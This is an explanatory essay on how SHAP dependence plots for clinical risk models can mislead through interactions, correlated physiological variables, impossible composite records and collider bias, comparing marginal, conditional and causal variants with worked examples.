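The model contains a second reversal, which Xu and colleagues do not discuss. Blood took longer to clot in the patients who died (59.5 seconds on average, against 47.3), but in the model a shorter clotting time went with higher risk. They also describe one patient as having a "322% risk" of a poor outcome. This is probably a log-odds of 3.22, which corresponds to a risk of 96%. Despite these problems, they recommend that clinicians watch for the thresholds in the plots, even when a patient's results are within the normal range.

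### Plots as reassurance

Most clinical papers use SHAP to describe a finished model. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 systematic review of models for patients with sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most often SHAP. These studies usually ranked the variables for the whole cohort, and few linked the results to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did. The review does not count how often an explanation led a team to change its model. Individual papers suggest authors mainly want to show that the model makes medical sense.

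This can lead them to overlook a warning. *Machine learning-based prediction of nasopharyngeal carcinoma risk* describes a model that predicts the risk of a cancer of the upper throat. Higher levels of one antibody against the Epstein–Barr virus raised the predicted risk, while higher levels of another, Rta-IgA, lowered it. Doctors use both antibodies as markers of this cancer, so the second result needs an explanation. The paper instead concludes that the model relies on "biologically plausible drivers".

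In other papers, the plots were almost certain to look reassuring. *Machine Learning for Predicting 12-Month Survival after Liver Transplantation* presents dependence plots for a logistic regression. Most are roughly straight, which the authors take as a sign that the predictions depend on additive effects and not on complex interactions. But a standard logistic regression has no interactions, and its plots are always straight on the log-odds scale, so they would look like this whatever the true relationships in the patient data. The plot for MELD, a score of liver disease severity, slopes in the expected direction, but the sign of the MELD coefficient would have shown that too.

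Authors also sometimes explain a property of the model as if it were a property of the disease. In *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, the dots for one tumour measurement spread out at extreme values, and the paper suggests that this may reflect the variety of cells in malignant tumours. Interactions in the model are a more likely cause, and the authors could have checked for them by colouring the dots.

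Developers who use SHAP to remove variables often choose those with small SHAP values. *Prognostic value of stress hyperglycemia ratio, hemoglobin glycation index, and glycemic variability* describes a model of irregular heart rhythm after surgery. Its developers dropped three variables with average SHAP values near zero, and the AUC stayed at 0.74. This kind of pruning simplifies a model but leaves in any variable that has a strong effect in the wrong direction.

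## Can the plot rise while a patient's predicted risk falls?

A reviewer checking whether a variable moves predicted risk in the wrong direction usually looks at the slope of the dots. In a model with interactions, that slope gives the wrong direction for some patients, and this can happen with only two variables.

### A two-variable example

Suppose a model's log-odds are

f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent measurements, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The marginal SHAP values come from four averages, as in the lactate example. With neither variable known, the average output is 0. With only x₁ known, x₂ averages out and the output is x₁. With only x₂ known, x₁ averages out and the output is 0. With both known, it is x₁ + 2x₁x₂. So x₁ adds x₁ if it comes first and x₁ + 2x₁x₂ if it comes second, and the average of the two is

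SHAP value of x₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂ = x₁(1 + x₂)

The other variable adds nothing if it comes first and 2x₁x₂ if it comes second, so its SHAP value is x₁x₂.

For patients whose x₂ is −0.75, the SHAP value of x₁ is 0.25x₁, which rises by 0.25 per unit of x₁. Their prediction is x₁ − 1.5x₁, or −0.5x₁, which falls by 0.5 per unit.

| x₁ | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ | Prediction (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
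| −1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +0.50 | −1.50 | −1.0 |

In the plot for x₁, the patient in the last row sits well above the patient in the first row, but has a predicted risk of 27%, compared with 62% for the first patient. The risk falls because the SHAP value of x₂, in the third column, drops by 0.75 for every unit increase in x₁, even though all four patients have the same x₂. The plot for x₁ does not show this drop.

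The reversal happens because the SHAP value of x₁ includes all of that variable's own effect but only half of the interaction. Suppose the variable's own effect has a positive slope m and the interaction adds a slope i. The dots then have a slope of m + i/2, and the prediction has a slope of m + i. When i is between −2m and −m, the full interaction outweighs the variable's own effect but half of it does not, so the prediction falls while the dots rise.

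In the example, this happens when x₂ is between −1 and −0.5, which covers about 15% of patients if x₂ follows a bell curve. For another 16%, with x₂ below −1, the prediction and the SHAP value both fall as x₁ rises. But the full plot mixes their dots with everyone else's, and the overall trend rises by 1 per unit of x₁. The trend therefore rises while predicted risk falls for about 31% of patients.

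Interactions among more variables widen the range in which the plot can rise while predicted risk falls. A variable gets only a third of a three-way interaction, so the range becomes −m to −3m. Bordt and von Luxburg add that a variable in several interactions can even have a SHAP value of zero, if the interactions' contributions cancel.

The problem is milder in the lactate model, whose plot shows the correct direction of lactate's effect on the prediction for both age groups but the wrong size. For patients over 75, the gap between the high and normal columns is 1.45, but a high result raises the predicted log-odds by 1.6. For younger patients, the gap is 1.15 and the increase is 1.0.

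If only pairs of variables interact, a reader can undo the split by doubling each dot's vertical distance from the main-effect curve. In the mortality model described earlier, people with a systolic pressure of 180 mmHg had SHAP values from about 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose the main effect at that pressure was 0.4, the middle of the range. Doubling the distances would widen the range to about 0 to 0.8, so a pressure of 180 would add almost nothing to the prediction for the people at the bottom, who are mostly older.

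### Three readings of a heart-disease plot

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, found the same reversal in a model trained on patients. They used a public dataset that pools heart-disease records from several hospitals, and trained boosted trees to predict who has the disease. They then imagined a doctor who wants to understand the prediction for a 43-year-old whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. A dependence plot for age invites three conclusions:

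- Stability: similar patients of about the same age have similar SHAP values.
- Extrapolation: a 53-year-old has a SHAP value of about zero, so this patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were ten years older.
- Monotonicity: the dots rise with age, so predicted risk rises with age.

The plot is a reasonable check on whether similar patients get similar SHAP values. In the boosted model, most patients aged around 43 had SHAP values between −0.3 and −0.1. The team also trained a random forest with no limit on tree depth. In that forest, one patient's 50 nearest neighbours had both positive and negative SHAP values for age, even when they were almost the same age, so a single patient's SHAP value doesn't show how age affects the forest's predictions for similar patients.

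Extrapolation and monotonicity can fail even where the dots look orderly. The team picked another patient scored by the boosted model and plotted the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. The dots rose with age, but the patient's individual curve showed predicted risk falling.

A patient's SHAP values must add up to the prediction, so the fall has to appear in the values of other variables. Günther and colleagues suggest that one of these is exercise-induced angina (chest pain brought on by exertion). Among neighbours who had this angina, its SHAP value ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so the value depended on something else about them, possibly their age. Günther and colleagues did not trace the fall further. Recomputing all of the patient's SHAP values at a higher age would show which variables account for it.

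Vertical scatter, the usual sign of an interaction, appears when patients differ in the variable that interacts with the plotted one. Similar patients hardly differ in that variable, so looking only at them can remove the scatter. In the two-variable example, the patients with an x₂ of −0.75 lie exactly on a rising line in the plot for x₁, with no scatter. The sign of an interaction is still visible in the plot for x₂, where the same patients form a vertical column.

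### How additive the model has to be

If a model is additive, it is safe to extrapolate from the plot and to infer monotonicity from it, because each variable's SHAP values trace the model's own curve for that variable. Conversely, if each variable's SHAP values depend only on that variable, the prediction is a sum of one-variable functions, so the model is additive. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with boosted trees of depth one. Each tree splits on only one variable, so no two variables can interact, and the patient's individual curve passed through the dots.

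SHAP values can be unstable even in an additive model. Its age curve can have a sharp step, and patients on either side of the step will get quite different values. Interactions do not always reverse the direction of an effect, as in the lactate model, but without additivity a reader can't be sure that the plotted direction is right for a given patient.

Few boosted models are exactly additive, so an approximate version of the result is more useful. For each variable, take the patients who share a value of it and measure the variance of their SHAP values. Averaged over all the patients in a region, this is the variance that the variable itself leaves unexplained. If it is at most ε for every one of the d variables, an additive model fits the predictions in that region with

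mean squared error ≤ d²ε

The curves of this additive model are the trend lines through the d dependence plots. The model's error for a patient is the sum of d leftovers, one per plot, where a leftover is the distance of the patient's dot from the trend line. Squaring this sum gives d² products of leftovers, each of which averages at most ε across patients.

The two-variable example reaches the bound exactly. Across all patients, the trend line is x₁ in the first plot and zero in the second. Both leftovers equal x₁x₂, which has a mean square of 1, so ε is 1 and the bound is 4. The additive model's error is 2x₁x₂, whose mean square is also 4, or four-fifths of the variance in the predictions.

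The typical error, in log-odds, is at most d times the typical scatter, so the bound soon becomes too loose to help as the number of variables, d, grows. If the dots in every plot scatter by 0.05 around the trend, the bound is 0.5 for a model with 10 variables and 2.3 for one with 46, like the pneumonia models. These figures assume that all the leftovers add up in the same direction. If they were uncorrelated, the errors would be no more than about 0.16 and 0.34. A developer can instead measure the error directly by adding up the trend lines and comparing the total with the model's predictions.

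We still can't tell from a small error how a patient's predicted risk would change if only their age changed, because the error is averaged over real patients and the altered record may combine values that no real patient has.

Conversely, Günther and colleagues prove that if a model never differs from some additive model by more than ε, even on the composite records that SHAP creates, the unexplained variance of each SHAP value is at most 4ε². Wide scatter in a plot therefore means the model is not close to additive. If the dots typically lie 0.3 from the trend, every additive model differs from the plotted model by at least 0.15 somewhere.

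### A band around the dots

The remedy that Günther and colleagues propose is an explanation card, a short sheet that accompanies an explanation and sets out which conclusions it supports. The supplier of the model has to do the analysis, so that the doctor does not need to know the theory. For a dependence plot, the main addition is a band, which the software draws in four steps:

1. Find the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, and note the range of each variable among them.
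2. Draw each neighbour's individual curve for age across that range.
3. Slide each of these curves up or down until it passes through that neighbour's dot.
4. At each age, mark the highest and the lowest of the curves.

For neighbour i, the height of the shifted curve at age a is

prediction for i at age a − actual prediction for i + SHAP value of age for i

In an additive model, all the shifted curves coincide and the band has no width. In the two-variable example, the dots for patients with an x₂ of −0.75 rise by 0.5 as x₁ goes from −1 to 1, but the band is 1.5 tall and slopes downwards.

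A narrow band means the doctor can read the plot as a change in prediction, at least for patients like this one. If the bottom of the band at 53 is higher than the top at 43, the model gives every patient in the group a higher risk at 53 than at 43, and the same check works for any two ages. A wide band means the dots are a poor guide to how the prediction would change, not that the model is at fault. To find out whether one patient's predicted risk rises or falls, the doctor needs that patient's own curve.

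The answer can differ between patients, even with the same model. The boosted trees produced a narrow band for a man they classified as having heart disease and a wide one for the patient whose risk fell with age, so a developer can't approve the age plot for every patient at once. The patients within each group are also less alike than "nearest neighbours" suggests, since the first man's group ranged in age from 29 to 62. Because the band marks the extremes, a single unusual neighbour can widen it.

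Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards stop doctors from misreading plots. They argue that the cards could help suppliers comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to come with the information users need to interpret the output. Those duties apply from December 2027 for some systems and from August 2028 for others.

### What a single SHAP value leaves open

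The cards grew out of a more pessimistic result by the same group. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when an explanation of one prediction carries any information about the model. Suppose a doctor knows only that a model is a decision tree and gives a patient a risk of 30%. Many trees fit that description, and the patient's SHAP values rule some of them out. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining trees are less flexible as a group, which the paper measures by how well they can fit random labels on other patients.

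SHAP values fail this test for every patient when tree depth is unlimited. A patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for records that share at least one measurement with that patient. A deep enough tree can put each of the other patients in a tiny group that contains none of those records, then give these other patients almost any predictions without changing the first patient's SHAP values.

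Trees of limited depth pass the test if there are enough other patients. This helps little with boosted models, because a sum of hundreds of shallow trees is equivalent to one very deep tree. SHAP values also pass if they come with a guarantee of stability, which is one reason the cards report a region around the patient. The guarantee can be quite weak. For a patient at 30% risk, it is enough for the SHAP values of everyone in the region to stay within tolerances that add up to less than 0.7.

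Even additive models fail the test if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because one patient's SHAP values determine the height of each curve at only one point. A dependence plot has a dot for every patient, so the dots together can trace the curve. The 2025 result is therefore a strong argument against interpreting one patient's SHAP values alone, but a much weaker one against dependence plots of additive models.

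*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on using a patient's SHAP value for a variable to infer whether raising that variable would raise or lower the prediction. Any rule for making this inference has one success rate on models whose prediction rises with the variable near the patient's value, and another on models whose prediction falls. In the worst case, the two rates cannot add up to more than 100%, which a coin toss already achieves.

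The proof builds two models that behave in opposite ways near the patient but give the same SHAP value. This is possible because SHAP values are measured relative to an average over background patients, many of whom are very different from this one. Changing the model's output for those patients can set the SHAP value to any number without changing the model's behaviour near this patient.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the variable can take a range of values around the patient's own, and some background patients fall outside that range. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks generally meet the second condition, but linear models do not. Boosted trees produce steps, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The argument holds even for a model with one variable, where a full dependence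 plot would show the curve perfectly, so it is again about a single SHAP value and not the whole plot.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks on five tabular datasets, none of them clinical, and three image datasets. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all of them. But their test of direction assumed that a high SHAP value means raising the variable would raise the output. That assumption would fail even for a linear model, because a variable with a positive weight gets a negative SHAP value when the patient's value is below average. The experiments show that a common misreading of SHAP values is unreliable, but they do not test the slope of a dependence plot.

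They advise changing the variable and running the model again. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the variable does, and a developer wants to know whether a shift of up to 5% in one variable can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs at random values have a better than 90% chance of detecting such a move. Testing ten variables together takes about 20,000 runs.

### Are clinical models close to additive?

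A defender of dependence plots can reply that these failures need strong interactions, and that many clinical models have only weak ones. Doctors already use additive models to score severity. Lengerich and colleagues point out that scores such as APACHE II and SAPS II add up points for each finding.

*Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* (2026) gives direct evidence about interactions in a model of high blood pressure trained on a Chilean national health survey. Boosted trees of depth one, which cannot represent interactions, reached an AUC of 0.889 on held-out people, compared with 0.890 for the version with interactions. The strongest interaction, between age and sex, had an average size of 0.024, at most a tenth the size of the main effects.

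Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that conditional SHAP can reliably answer questions about a model only if the model has no interactions, and they advise developers to train an additive model on the same data. If its accuracy matches the original model's, they consider the SHAP values generally trustworthy. The additive model fell short when they predicted which kind of tree covers a plot of land. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 80% for a neural network, but adding a few interactions raised its accuracy to 82%.

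Medicine may have such cases too. *Understanding Structured Health Data through Interaction-Aware Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) starts from the view that predictions from health records often depend on how variables act together. The blood pressure model is one example of the opposite and does not show what is typical.

Equal accuracy shows that the data can be predicted without interactions, but the model in use may still contain them. Bordt and von Luxburg measured interactions in several types of model on four non-medical datasets. One type, which predicts from the most similar past cases, had very strong interactions even though it tended to be less accurate than an additive model. The random forest for heart disease may also contain unnecessary interactions, since nothing in its training discouraged them.

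An interaction that barely affects the AUC may still make predicted risk move in the opposite direction from the plot for a small group of patients, such as those with an unusual combination of illnesses. If an additive model is as accurate, a hospital can avoid this problem by using it instead, because its plots show the correct direction for every patient.

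## What happens when physiological variables move together?

Even an additive model can have misleading plots if its variables are correlated, as many physiological measurements are. Systolic pressure is the peak pressure in each heartbeat, and mean arterial pressure is the average over the whole beat, so a patient with a low value of one nearly always has a low value of the other. Suppose that in an intensive-care cohort their correlation is 0.9 and both follow a bell curve. Let x₁ be systolic pressure and x₂ mean pressure, both standardised so that 0 is the cohort's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

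### Credit for a variable the model does not use

Suppose a model uses only systolic pressure, and its log-odds of death, apart from a constant, are

f = −x₁

Low systolic pressure raises the predicted risk, but mean pressure does not affect it. Marginal SHAP gives mean pressure a value of zero for every patient, so its dependence plot is flat.

In conditional SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output among patients who match this patient on every variable in S. If only the mean pressure is known, the expected systolic pressure is 0.9x₂, so the expected output is −0.9x₂. Mean pressure therefore contributes −0.9x₂ if it comes first. If it comes second it contributes nothing, because the systolic pressure already determines the output. The average of the two is

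conditional SHAP value of mean pressure = −0.45x₂

The plot is a clean downward line, even though the model does not use mean pressure. Changing the mean pressure in a patient's record would not change the prediction, but a reviewer would naturally conclude from the plot that low mean pressure raises the predicted risk.

The plot for systolic pressure changes too. Its conditional SHAP value is −x₁ + 0.45x₂, so patients with the same systolic pressure get different values if their mean pressures differ. The dots scatter vertically even though the model has no interactions. Vertical scatter indicates an interaction only in a marginal plot.

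*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in survey data from 25,535 Americans. The team trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, and marginal SHAP gave it zero credit. When the team added it to the variables to be explained, conditional SHAP gave it some credit and the other variables relatively less. A conditional plot can thus depend on which variables the analyst includes, even when the model does not use them.

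### An accurate plot with a misleading direction

Marginal SHAP has its own trap. Suppose another hospital's model uses both pressures:

g = −2x₁ + x₂

Its outputs correlate at 0.93 with those of the systolic-only model, so the two would rank most patients similarly. But the marginal SHAP value of mean pressure is now x₂, so its plot slopes steeply upwards, as if high mean pressure were dangerous.

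| Mean arterial pressure | Systolic-only model | Two-pressure model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP value | 0 | x₂ |
| Conditional SHAP value | −0.45x₂ | 0.1x₂ − 0.45x₁ |
| Slope of the marginal plot | 0 | +1 |
| Slope of the conditional plot | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Change in average prediction per unit of mean pressure | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The upward slope is true of the model. If someone raised the mean pressure in a record and left the systolic pressure alone, the predicted risk would rise. Real patients' pressures seldom move separately, though, and the last row of the table shows that patients with higher mean pressure get lower predictions on average from both models. The positive weight applies to an unusual comparison, between patients with equal systolic but different mean pressures. It is poor evidence that high mean pressure harms anyone. (Mean pressure may be acting as a suppressor here,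 a variable that improves prediction by correcting another.)

Such signs are also unstable. In a linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two variables makes the uncertainty in each weight about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The sum of the two weights has less than half the uncertainty of either weight alone. Both models have weights that add up to −1, so a modest dataset may not be enough to choose between them. Retraining on a new sample of patients could then flip the slope for mean pressure with hardly any change in accuracy.

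More flexible models have the same problem. Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025) warn in *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box* that when variables depend on each other, models that perform equally well may rely on different variables. Xu and colleagues' model of bloodstream infections, with its opposite slopes for creatinine and urea, may be an example.

The linear mortality model also produced a surprising result, with higher systolic pressure lowering the predicted risk of death, the opposite of the pattern in Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the reason. Frail people with low blood pressure could account for it, as could the correlation between blood pressure and age, but the plot cannot distinguish between these explanations.

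### Which version is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages in 2017, but their software approximated these with marginal averages, which assumes that the variables are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that marginal averages are the right quantity, and that attempts to improve on the approximation were mistaken.

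The argument for marginal SHAP distinguishes a patient's real blood pressure from the number entered into the program. In the body, systolic and diastolic pressure have common causes, but in the program, only the inputs cause the output. An input's effect can therefore be found by setting it to a value without changing the distribution of the other inputs. Marginal SHAP does this and averages the output over the other inputs. The counterexample to conditional SHAP is a model that takes two yes-or-no variables that are always equal and returns the first. Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to the second variable, which the model never uses.

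This is consistent with the null-player property, under which a player who adds nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues point out that the property applies to v(S), not to the model's formula. Learning the second variable's value changes the expected output, so the variable is not a null player in the conditional game.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue instead for the conditional average. For someone who knows only some of the patient's values, it is the guess at the model's output with the smallest expected squared error. A doctor who knows only that a patient's mean pressure is low should expect the systolic-only model to predict a high risk. In the paper's simulations with a linear model and three equally correlated variables, every method that allowed for the correlation beat ordinary KernelSHAP once the correlation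 exceeded 0.05.

These simulations cannot settle the dispute, because Aas and colleagues measured accuracy against the exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, but measured accuracy against each variable's weight times its distance from the average, which is its marginal SHAP value. In both sets of experiments, the version that matched the chosen standard was more accurate.

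Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the question, and they give an example for each side. The first is a logistic regression that predicts whether people will default on a loan. The team ranked each applicant's variables by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, since a variable's marginal SHAP value in a linear model is exactly the change that this replacement undoes. The result still shows that applicants who want to change the model's decision need the marginal version.

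For the other example, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a kind of regression that tends to pick one variable from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than marginal SHAP did, because it assigned importance to genes the lasso had dropped. However, marginal SHAP did about as well when they used an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated variables. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

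*Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) restates the two versions as clinical questions. Marginal SHAP measures how the predicted risk would change, on average, if a random patient's blood pressure were set to this patient's value, after some of the other variables had already been set to this patient's values. Conditional SHAP compares the average prediction in two groups of real patients, one matched to this patient on some variables and the other matched on those variables and blood pressure.

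Marginal SHAP is usually the better starting point for finding spurious associations, since the aim is to learn what the model uses. Conditional SHAP can attribute part of a prediction to a correlated variable that the model doesn't use. Ter-Minassian and colleagues imagine a model that recommends surgery to men and not to women, in a population where men are more often eligible for it. Marginal SHAP attributes the recommendation entirely to sex, while conditional SHAP attributes part of it to eligibility, making the model look fairer than it is.

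Conditional SHAP can help a developer who has removed a sensitive variable, such as ethnicity, check whether other variables are acting as proxies for it. A large conditional value for the removed variable would be a warning, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also identify the proxies. Conditional SHAP does not necessarily reveal physiology. Ter-Minassian and colleagues point out that it still explains the model's output, so if the model has missed a relationship in the data, neither version of SHAP will show it.

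### Impossible patients and unknown distributions

Marginal SHAP runs the model on composite records, and when variables are correlated, some of these records describe impossible patients. Suppose a model uses systolic and diastolic pressure (the lowest pressure between beats). For a patient in shock with a pressure of 80/50, the software keeps the systolic value of 80 and copies diastolic values from the background patients. If those values are normally distributed with a mean of 70 mmHg and a standard deviation of 12, about one in five of these composites has a diastolic pressure above its systolic pressure.

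This does no harm in a linear model, whose weights are the same everywhere, but a boosted-tree model's output for such a record may be arbitrary. Suppose two models agree on every real patient, but one adds 3 to the log-odds whenever diastolic pressure exceeds systolic. For the patient in shock, that model's marginal SHAP values would be about 0.3 higher for systolic pressure and 0.3 lower for diastolic than the other model's. Exact conditional SHAP would give the same values for both models. The sickest patients are most exposed to this problem because their values are the least compatible with those of typical background patients.

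*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) cites work showing that someone can also exploit marginal SHAP by building a model whose behaviour on unrealistic records hides its bias.

Yet there may be no way to find out which variable a model uses without such records. In the GitHub discussion *TreeSHAP is not exact*, SHAP's developer imagines two perfectly correlated inputs, only one of which affects the output. The two always change together in realistic data, so identifying the one that matters would require a record in which they differ, which no real patient has.

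Conditional SHAP avoids impossible patients only if the variables' joint distribution is known, which it almost never is. Aas and colleagues offer several ways to estimate it. The simplest assumes that the variables jointly follow a bell curve. The expected value of one standardised variable given another is then their correlation times the known value, which gives the 0.9x₂ above. Hospital data fit this assumption badly because they include skewed blood tests and yes-or-no diagnoses. Another method averages over patients who resemble this one on the known variables. It worked well with up to about three known variables, but with more, there are too few similar patients.

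*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, a 2020 critique, concludes that both choices have serious drawbacks, and researchers still disagree about which to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and tries a newer way to estimate it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) also works on the conditional version but calls the choice "not a settled matter". It provides confidence intervals for a variable's overall conditional importance, which earlier software lacked. These intervals do not apply to the individual dots in a dependence plot.

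### What common software computes

KernelSHAP computes the marginal version, and shapr, a package from Aas and colleagues' group, computes the conditional one. For tree models, the version depends on how the developer runs the program. According to SHAP's documentation, since version 0.47 its tree explainer by default computes marginal SHAP if the developer supplies background data and the tree-path variant otherwise. Earlier versions defaulted to marginal SHAP. The tree explainer in shapiq, another package, uses the tree-path variant by default.

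The tree-path variant weights each branch by its share of the training patients. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that these weights implicitly assume that the variable at the split is independent of the others, although people often describe the variant as conditional. In a tree version of the systolic-only model, it would assign mean pressure a value of zero, as marginal SHAP does, because no tree splits on mean pressure.

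When a tree uses both pressures, the result can depend on which one it splits on first. For example, a tree might return 1 if systolic and mean pressure are both low, and 0 otherwise. Among 100 training patients, 40 have both low, 5 have only a low systolic pressure, 5 have only a low mean pressure, and 50 have neither. For a patient with both low, the output is 0.6 above the baseline. Marginal and conditional SHAP both assign 0.30 to each pressure, as expected from the symmetry of the model and data.

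Now suppose the tree splits on systolic pressure first. When only mean pressure is known, and it is low, the tree-path variant sends 45% of the weight down the low-systolic branch because 45 of the 100 patients have low systolic pressure. But 40 of the 45 patients with low mean pressure (89%) also have low systolic pressure. The variant assigns SHAP values of 0.52 to systolic pressure and 0.08 to mean pressure. If the tree splits on mean pressure first, its predictions are the same, but the two SHAP values swap.

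*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that the tree-path variant of SHAP can give different values for models with the same outputs, whereas marginal and conditional SHAP cannot. Averaging over hundreds of trees may reduce these differences but is not guaranteed to eliminate them.

If a paper reports only "SHAP values", readers therefore cannot interpret the slope for one of several correlated variables. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist to make authors report such assumptions. For a dependence plot, readers most need the version of SHAP, the background data and the software settings. If a paper omits these, a probability scale may indicate marginal mode, because the SHAP package can convert a boosted model's SHAP values from log-odds to probabilities only in that mode.

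### Separating direct and indirect credit

Michiels and colleagues try to avoid the choice by splitting each conditional SHAP value into a direct part and an indirect part that works through other variables. The software adds the patient's values one variable at a time. It first sets the new variable to the patient's value while keeping the distribution of the still unknown variables fixed, and the resulting change in the model's average output is the direct part. It then updates that distribution to reflect the new value, and the further change is the indirect part. The software averages each part over all the orders in which the variables can be added.

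In the systolic-only model, mean pressure has a direct part of zero and an indirect part of −0.45x₂, so the split shows that the model does not use mean pressure. In the two-pressure model, mean pressure has a direct part of −0.55 and an indirect part of +0.90 for a patient whose pressures are both one standard deviation below average. These add up to its conditional SHAP value of +0.35. The low mean pressure itself lowers the prediction, but it is also a sign of low systolic pressure, which raises the prediction by more.

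Michiels and colleagues suggest that the indirect part could be useful to patients. In their example, a model predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate alone, and obesity gets indirect credit because obese patients more often have a high heart rate. They reason that losing weight could lower the heart rate and with it the predicted risk. Weight loss might have this effect, but the split between direct and indirect credit does not show that it would. If the model used only obesity, a high heart rate would get indirect credit in the same way, even though slowing the heart with a drug would not reduce obesity.

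*Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which introduced an earlier form of the split, deals with this by requiring a diagram of which variables cause which. Few people could draw that diagram with confidence for intensive-care data, and a wrong one can give wrong explanations. Michiels and colleagues avoid the diagram, but their version needs an estimate of how the variables are distributed together. They had not tested it with clinicians and accept that some experts may not be interested in the distinction.

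A simpler option, also proposed by Aas and colleagues, is to treat the correlated variables as a group. In these two models, the SHAP values of the two pressures add up to the same total under either version. Plotted against systolic pressure, this total slopes down by 1.0 per unit in the systolic-only model and by 1.1 in the two-pressure model, so the models no longer appear to conflict. But the combined plot hides the positive weight on mean pressure, which still affects predictions for patients whose two pressures diverge.

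## Does an implausible direction mean that the model is wrong?

Correlation is only one reason why a slope can run in an implausible direction. The variable may be correcting for another one, or the pattern may come from how doctors selected and treated the patients. In all these cases the model may be predicting correctly, and changing it to fix the slope can make it worse.

### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

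Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor who measures blood glucose to find out whether a patient has diabetes. The patient was supposed to skip breakfast but ate it anyway. In their simulation,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

Breakfast carbohydrate averages 60 g, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes do not influence each other.

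Take two patients with a glucose of 125. One ate 20 g of carbohydrate, which accounts for 8 points and leaves 117. That is close to the 125 expected of a diabetic patient who has eaten nothing, and far from the 85 expected of a healthy one. The other ate 100 g, which accounts for 40 points and leaves exactly 85. The first patient has about a 96% chance of diabetes and the second about 0.006%. Martin and Haufe's formula for this probability, rewritten in log-odds, is

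log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate

The model is additive, so its marginal SHAP plot for carbohydrate is a straight line that falls by 0.16 per gram. Another 10 g at breakfast divides the predicted odds of diabetes by about five. This is implausible as a causal effect, but no model with these two variables can predict better.

A reviewer who corrected the slope would make the model's predictions worse. A constraint like those in the bladder cancer model, which stopped the predicted risk from moving in the wrong direction, would flatten the carbohydrate curve and force the model to rely on glucose alone. The predicted risk for the patient who ate 20 g would then fall from 96% to 7%, and the AUC would fall from 0.998 to 0.977.

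Carbohydrate intake is a suppressor variable. It does not predict diabetes by itself, since patients have a 15% risk whatever they ate, but it improves the prediction by letting the model remove the part of the glucose reading that came from breakfast.

The negative sign comes from collider bias. A collider is a common effect of two causes. Here, glucose is a collider because both diabetes and breakfast affect it. Breakfast size and diabetes are unrelated across all patients, but negatively related among patients with the same glucose, because those who ate a large breakfast could have reached that level without diabetes. A model with glucose as an input in effect compares patients with the same glucose, so it learns the negative relation.

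The same thing can happen to a real cause of disease. In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe made a high body mass index raise the risk of diabetes. Both body mass index and diabetes raised two blood sugar measurements. Once those measurements were known, a high body mass index partly explained them, so its Shapley values suggested it protected against diabetes.

### Shapley values with a causal diagram

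Martin and Haufe's remedy is a variant they call causal context Shapley, or cc-Shapley. It needs a diagram of which variables cause which. The credit for a variable, given a set S of other variables, is

(average outcome when the variable is observed and S is set) − (average outcome when S is set)

The software averages this credit over all sets S with Shapley's usual weights. Setting a variable means imagining that someone forced it to a value, which cuts it off from its normal causes. If a nurse used a drip to bring a patient's glucose to 125, we could not infer anything about diabetes or breakfast from the reading. Also knowing what the patient ate for breakfast would not help us infer diabetes, so carbohydrate gets zero credit.

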